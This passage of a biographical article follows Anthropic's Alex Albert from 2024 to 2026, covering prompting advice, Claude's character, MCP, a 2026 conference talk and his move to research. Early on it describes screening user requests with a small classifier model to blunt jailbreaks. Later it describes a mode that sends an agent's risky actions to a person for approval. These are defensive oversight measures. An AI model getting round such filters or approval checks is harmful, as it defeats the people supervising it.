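Part of his reasoning was that ordinary users would soon be unable to judge the models. He couldn't tell whether an answer to a graduate-level physics question was right, so his preference between two such answers was weak evidence of which was better. Popular rankings in which people voted between two models' answers had the same weakness.

Labenz was more worried about the apps that other companies built on these models. He had found calling services that would clone a politician's voice, ring any number he gave them and say whatever he liked. Albert advised developers not to put every rule into the main prompt, where the model might overlook one and a jailbreak would be more likely to work. Instead, they should first send each request to a small, cheap model such as Claude 3 Haiku and have it reply with a single letter for the category. The app could then block the request, pass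 it to the larger model, or pass it on with a note to be careful. Developers could make the filter more accurate by looking up similar requests that people had already scored and including them as examples. Albert said this had improved results by double-digit percentages in some cases.

In 2023 he had called this sort of filter a "band-aid", but he was talking about whether filters could make up for a badly aligned model. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an app developer can't retrain Claude. Labenz guessed that a simple filter would catch well over 90% of clearly criminal requests, and Albert agreed, though neither offered data.

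### What Claude is told about itself

Labenz was surprised that Anthropic let Claude discuss its own "subjective experience", since the safe corporate choice would have been to train it not to. Albert credited the company's work on Claude's character, led by the researcher Amanda Askell. "We're just honest with Claude about the things we know", he said, and also about what Anthropic doesn't know. Anthropic presented the possibilities and didn't push the model towards one answer.

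"Telling" Claude something here means training it. Albert explained that this was part of constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles and those judgements are used in training. Labenz then said that some people he knew believed Claude was conscious, partly because it sometimes said so, and that they pointed to humans' long history of denying the moral status of others. But if Anthropic trains Claude to treat the question as open, Claude's thoughtful answers about its inner life are at least partly a result of that training, so they are weak evidence either way.

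Albert wouldn't say whether he thought Claude had experiences, or give a probability. He asked how he could know that Labenz had any. That is a fair philosophical point, but people have similar brains and bodies, which gives them a reason to trust each other's reports of experience that they lack with a language model. He said that Anthropic had started to look at moral patienthood, or whether something's interests matter for its own sake.

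### The question about the frontier

Labenz had often heard, though never from anyone at Anthropic, that the company avoided advancing the state of the art. The idea was to keep up with the best models without beating them, so that rivals wouldn't feel pressure to cut corners on safety. He asked Albert whether this was true.

"We've never claimed nor said that at all," Albert replied. He said the company had made no public statement about how capable its releases would be, and referred listeners to the post about its core views on AI safety, which he had studied while interviewing for the job. He admitted that this was "not a great answer". His reply did not address whether anyone at Anthropic had ever favoured holding back or had told outsiders so privately.

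Claude 3 matched or beat GPT-4 on many key benchmarks, according to Anthropic's own results, so if the company had a policy of staying just behind competitors, that policy had ended by March 2024. Later in the interview, Albert said Anthropic intended to "responsibly go as fast as we can" in producing better models.

Labenz also wondered whether AI safety was turning out to be easier than people had feared. A year earlier, Albert had put himself in Anthropic's intermediate scenario. He now thought the research was "trending well" and mentioned progress in alignment and in understanding what happens inside models, but he said the uncertainty was still very wide and that these weren't his fields.

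## Claude Relations and the move to research, 2024 to 2026

Albert was Anthropic's head of developer relations when he last posted to his newsletter, on 9 May 2024. By 27 January 2025, when he advertised a job working with him on the social network Bluesky, he was calling the work "Claude Relations". He wrote that the job wouldn't be "your typical developer relations position" and that he wanted technical people with unusual backgrounds and perspectives. His Bluesky profile gave his own title as Head of Claude Relations.

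He didn't explain in the advert how the job would differ, but his other posts that month give some idea. On 16 January he told programmers about a simpler way to set up the reuse of stored prompt text, and told app users how to change Claude's font. Six days later he announced an iPhone widget and a video course for developers. About half of these posts were for anyone who used the app, so Claude Relations seems to have meant explaining the model to general users as well as programmers, though a few weeks of posts are thin evidence. According to AI Engineer, his responsibilities also grew to include product work, startup partnerships and developer strategy.

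### Presenting Claude to developers

In June 2024 Albert gave a keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build software with language models, and presented two new features, Artifacts and Projects. Artifacts opens a panel beside the chat for the documents, graphics and small working apps Claude makes. Projects lets a team store reference material, such as code or a style guide, for Claude to use across chats. Albert argued that companies were wasting an opportunity when they added a chatbot to existing software and left the rest unchanged. A month earlier he had told Labenz that the empty text box put people off, and these features were an early attempt at a better interface.

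He also showed Claude turning a picture of a table into structured text, according to *Lessons from Alex Albert*, a summary of his talks. In July he acknowledged that prompting Claude to read images had been "a tough nut to crack". A better prompt could improve Claude's reasoning about an image, but hardly improved its ability to see what was there.

On his blog, Willison collected that remark and about a dozen of Albert's other announcements and tips, several of them about money. Albert had always recommended putting examples in prompts, but each one made every request slower and more expensive. In August 2024 Anthropic introduced prompt caching, which lets a developer store the unchanging part of a prompt and reuse it. Anthropic charged about a tenth of the normal price for the reused text. Albert suggested having a large model write many examples, then caching them in a prompt for a smaller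 one. In October he pointed out that developers could combine caching with a half-price service for requests that could wait up to a day, for a discount close to 95%. The full discount applied only to the cached text, so a developer's whole bill would fall by less.

That month Anthropic also released computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In one of his sample prompts, Albert told Claude to find a government dataset, train a program to classify it and chart the results. He also told Claude not to "get discouraged" if the work went badly at first.

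The most influential launch he publicised was probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released on 25 November 2024. MCP is a standard for connecting language models to other software. A programmer writes a small program, called a server, that lists what a model can read and do in an application. Any chatbot that follows the standard can then use that server, so nobody has to build a new connection for every pairing of chatbot and application. Willison's favourite early example let Claude read and change a database on his own computer. He found the setup clunky because users had to edit a configuration file by hand and could run servers only on their own machines.

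On 2 January 2025 Albert posted the highlights of a plan for the next versions of MCP, starting with support for servers on other machines. A year later, Anthropic counted 100 million downloads a month and called MCP the industry standard. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of people using it must be far smaller. Albert's documented role was to publicise the standard and tell developers what was coming.

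### The closing talk of May 2026

Anthropic held its developer conference, Code with Claude, in San Francisco on 6 May 2026. Many of the talks were about agents, models that work through long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) describes a feature that lets a lead agent hand parts of a job to specialist agents. Another feature uses a separate grader to check an agent's work against the developer's criteria and send it back for revision until it passes. In Anthropic's own tests, the grader raised the success rate on the hardest problems by up to 10 percentage points.

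Albert closed the day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). He reported that Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real problems in software projects, had risen in a year from 62% with Sonnet 3.7 to 87% with Opus 4.7, which means it failed about two-thirds fewer problems. The test is close to the kind Albert had asked for in 2024, but scores were already nearing the point where it could no longer separate good models from better ones.

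It is not certain who gave the talk. The agenda in Anthropic's *The capability curve* (2026) lists another employee, Theo Chu, as the only speaker. But Albert posted that day that he would be at the conference, and according to a summary by TraeAI, a site that tracks his posts, he also announced a talk. Albert most likely replaced or joined Chu after Anthropic published the agenda.

*Lessons from Alex Albert* also credits the talk to him and summarises its advice. Earlier coding agents tended to start work before planning it and then repeat the same failed fix, while newer ones could back up and try something else. Developers should therefore retest their "scaffolding", the extra prompts and code they put around a model to make up for its weaknesses, because scaffolding that helped an old model can hold back a new one. Albert, whom Anthropic originally hired to write prompts, gave much the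 same advice in an interview that month, so this seems to be his own view.

The talk also covered a mode that checks an agent's proposed actions and asks a person to approve risky ones. In 2024 Albert had recommended using a small model to screen users' requests. This mode instead checks Claude's actions before it takes them, which matters more once Claude can delete files or change a database.

### Moving to research

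InfoQ called Albert the head of developer relations. Eleven days later, Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026) introduced him as a research product manager, and his X profile also lists "Research". In September 2026, AI Engineer's biography still listed him as leading Claude Relations, which was at least four months out of date.

Albert doesn't seem to have announced the move, so its date is known only roughly. He was still head of Claude Relations in early February 2025 and had changed jobs by 17 May 2026. InfoQ was probably using an old title, because in the interview he described the research team's routines in detail, which would be hard to do after less than two weeks. He was still promoting new models in September 2025, but that is weak evidence that he hadn't yet moved, since research product managers work on launches too.

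The role has changed. Anthropic advertised for a *Product Manager, Research* to turn applied research into products. In what appears to be a newer version of the advert, the product manager is responsible for the "ideation and deployment of new models and products". A product manager normally decides what a product should do and keeps its development on course, and on this team the product is increasingly the model.

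### How Anthropic plans a model

Albert told Peter Yang, who hosts Behind the Craft, that every new model gets a specification of what it should be good at. The team chooses a few large goals, such as coding or office work, before the first stage of training. It gets its ideas from talking to business customers and from Anthropic employees who run into Claude's limits in their own work. The product managers then stay with the model until launch.

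These choices are bets, because nobody knows what a model can do until late in training. That complicates safety as well as product planning. If the team can't be sure how well a model will code, it also can't be sure how well it will find security flaws, and may have to settle some safeguards late.

User feedback arrives through many channels and in huge quantities, so the team has Claude sort it into themes. The team then makes artificial versions of a common problem and turns them into an evaluation, or test. Suppose thousands of people complain, in different words, that Claude gives long answers to simple questions. Claude could group the complaints and write several hundred new simple questions, and a tester could count how many of the next model's answers were too long. The team could then try to reduce that number in training.

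This is a much better use of feedback than reading a sample of angry messages, but like Albert's jailbreak score, it relies on a model to assess itself. If Claude misunderstands a type of complaint, the team may never build a test for it. People also can't complain about faults they don't notice.

Albert's main example was adaptive thinking. Users of earlier models switched extended reasoning on or off, whereas newer models determine when a question needs it. The team checks whether questions that deserve more thought trigger it, and adjusts the behaviour from one model to the next. Albert said the model often lacks the context to judge how much thought a question needs. A person asked what to do today would give a stranger a generic answer but think properly about a close friend's question.

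StationLM's *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (2026), a podcast summary, suggests that tests like these are becoming central to the job. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research, said in July that evaluations were replacing product managers' written plans.

The team also has to consider the "harness", meaning the prompt and tools that each app puts around the model. The same model can behave quite differently in Claude's chat app and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so testing it in one app may reveal little about how it behaves in another. Albert had given an example in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Alex Albert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 launch* (2025). Anthropic had put Sonnet 4.5 into its office chat with instructions to write in lowercase, be slightly ironic and join in only when it wanted to. Albert said it had become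 a competitive poster.

He also explained "dreaming", a feature that Anthropic had just added to its agents. When an agent is idle, it goes through its stored notes from earlier work, looks for contradictions and removes what it no longer needs. Albert described this as prompting the model to review past conversations and summarise the themes.

Albert also told Yang he thought product managers should spend their time on decisions they can't reverse. Claude can build a first version of a program in a day instead of two to four weeks, so he considered detailed plans for reversible work a waste of time. "If it's not a one-way door, then it's essentially free," he said. This makes sense for a prototype that only colleagues will see but is less convincing for anything the public uses, although Albert did count promises to users among the decisions that are hard to reverse.

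### Character and consciousness

Yang and Albert spent more than eleven minutes on Claude's character, longer than on any other subject. Albert thought character had become more important because agents now work for long periods and make many decisions. Claude's values affect those decisions, and a person may see only the result. In 2024 he had discussed character mostly as how Claude talked about itself.

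Albert was describing other people's work here, chiefly Askell's. StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* notes that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, had called character central to the product's success. So the company has both a commercial and a safety reason to work on character, and the two could conflict if customers preferred a model that objected less.

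In 2024 Albert said only that Anthropic was starting to look at whether Claude's interests might matter morally. He later said that the company employs people whose whole job is to think about what it would mean for Claude to be conscious. This suggests that Anthropic takes the question seriously, but it isn't evidence for either answer. The company has no official position on whether Claude is conscious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that "we don't know if the models are conscious", a line quoted in the full title of StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*

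### Progress and risk

Most of Albert's other public statements from 2025 and 2026 are about how quickly AI is improving. On 10 January 2025 he predicted that people would "soon find it crazy" that developers had typed code by hand all day. Later that month he wrote that as AI's abilities grew exponentially, so would the range of things one person could build.

He was more careful about the longer term when he appeared on the technology show TBPN that September. He said Anthropic's founders had consistently believed that very powerful AI could arrive within five years, and that seeing the company's internal trends made this hard to dismiss, but he did not make the forecast himself. He also pointed out that people now complained when a model was lazy about labelling the types of data in a program, which showed how much their expectations had risen in three years. He was there to promote a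 new model, which gave him a reason to stress progress.

In 2026 he publicised company data on how much of Claude's development Claude was already doing. According to TraeAI's machine-generated summary of his post, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its software, engineers' output had risen eightfold, and Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks had risen from 26% to 76% in six months. If the summary is right that some researchers hadn't written code by hand for months, his prediction of January 2025 had largely come true at Anthropic. The eightfold figure is harder to interpret, because eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as much useful work.

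The data probably came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also estimates that the length of task a model can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Sonnet 3.7 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, an eightfold increase, or three doublings. TraeAI's summary adds that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, might come sooner than expected.

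This seems to be about the closest Albert has come to discussing the risks of AI in public since 2024. In 2023 he discussed regulation, a pause in development, and who should control the technology, though his views were unsettled. He appears to have said almost nothing on these subjects in 2025 or 2026, including whether he still thinks it is too early for the regulation his employer now wants.
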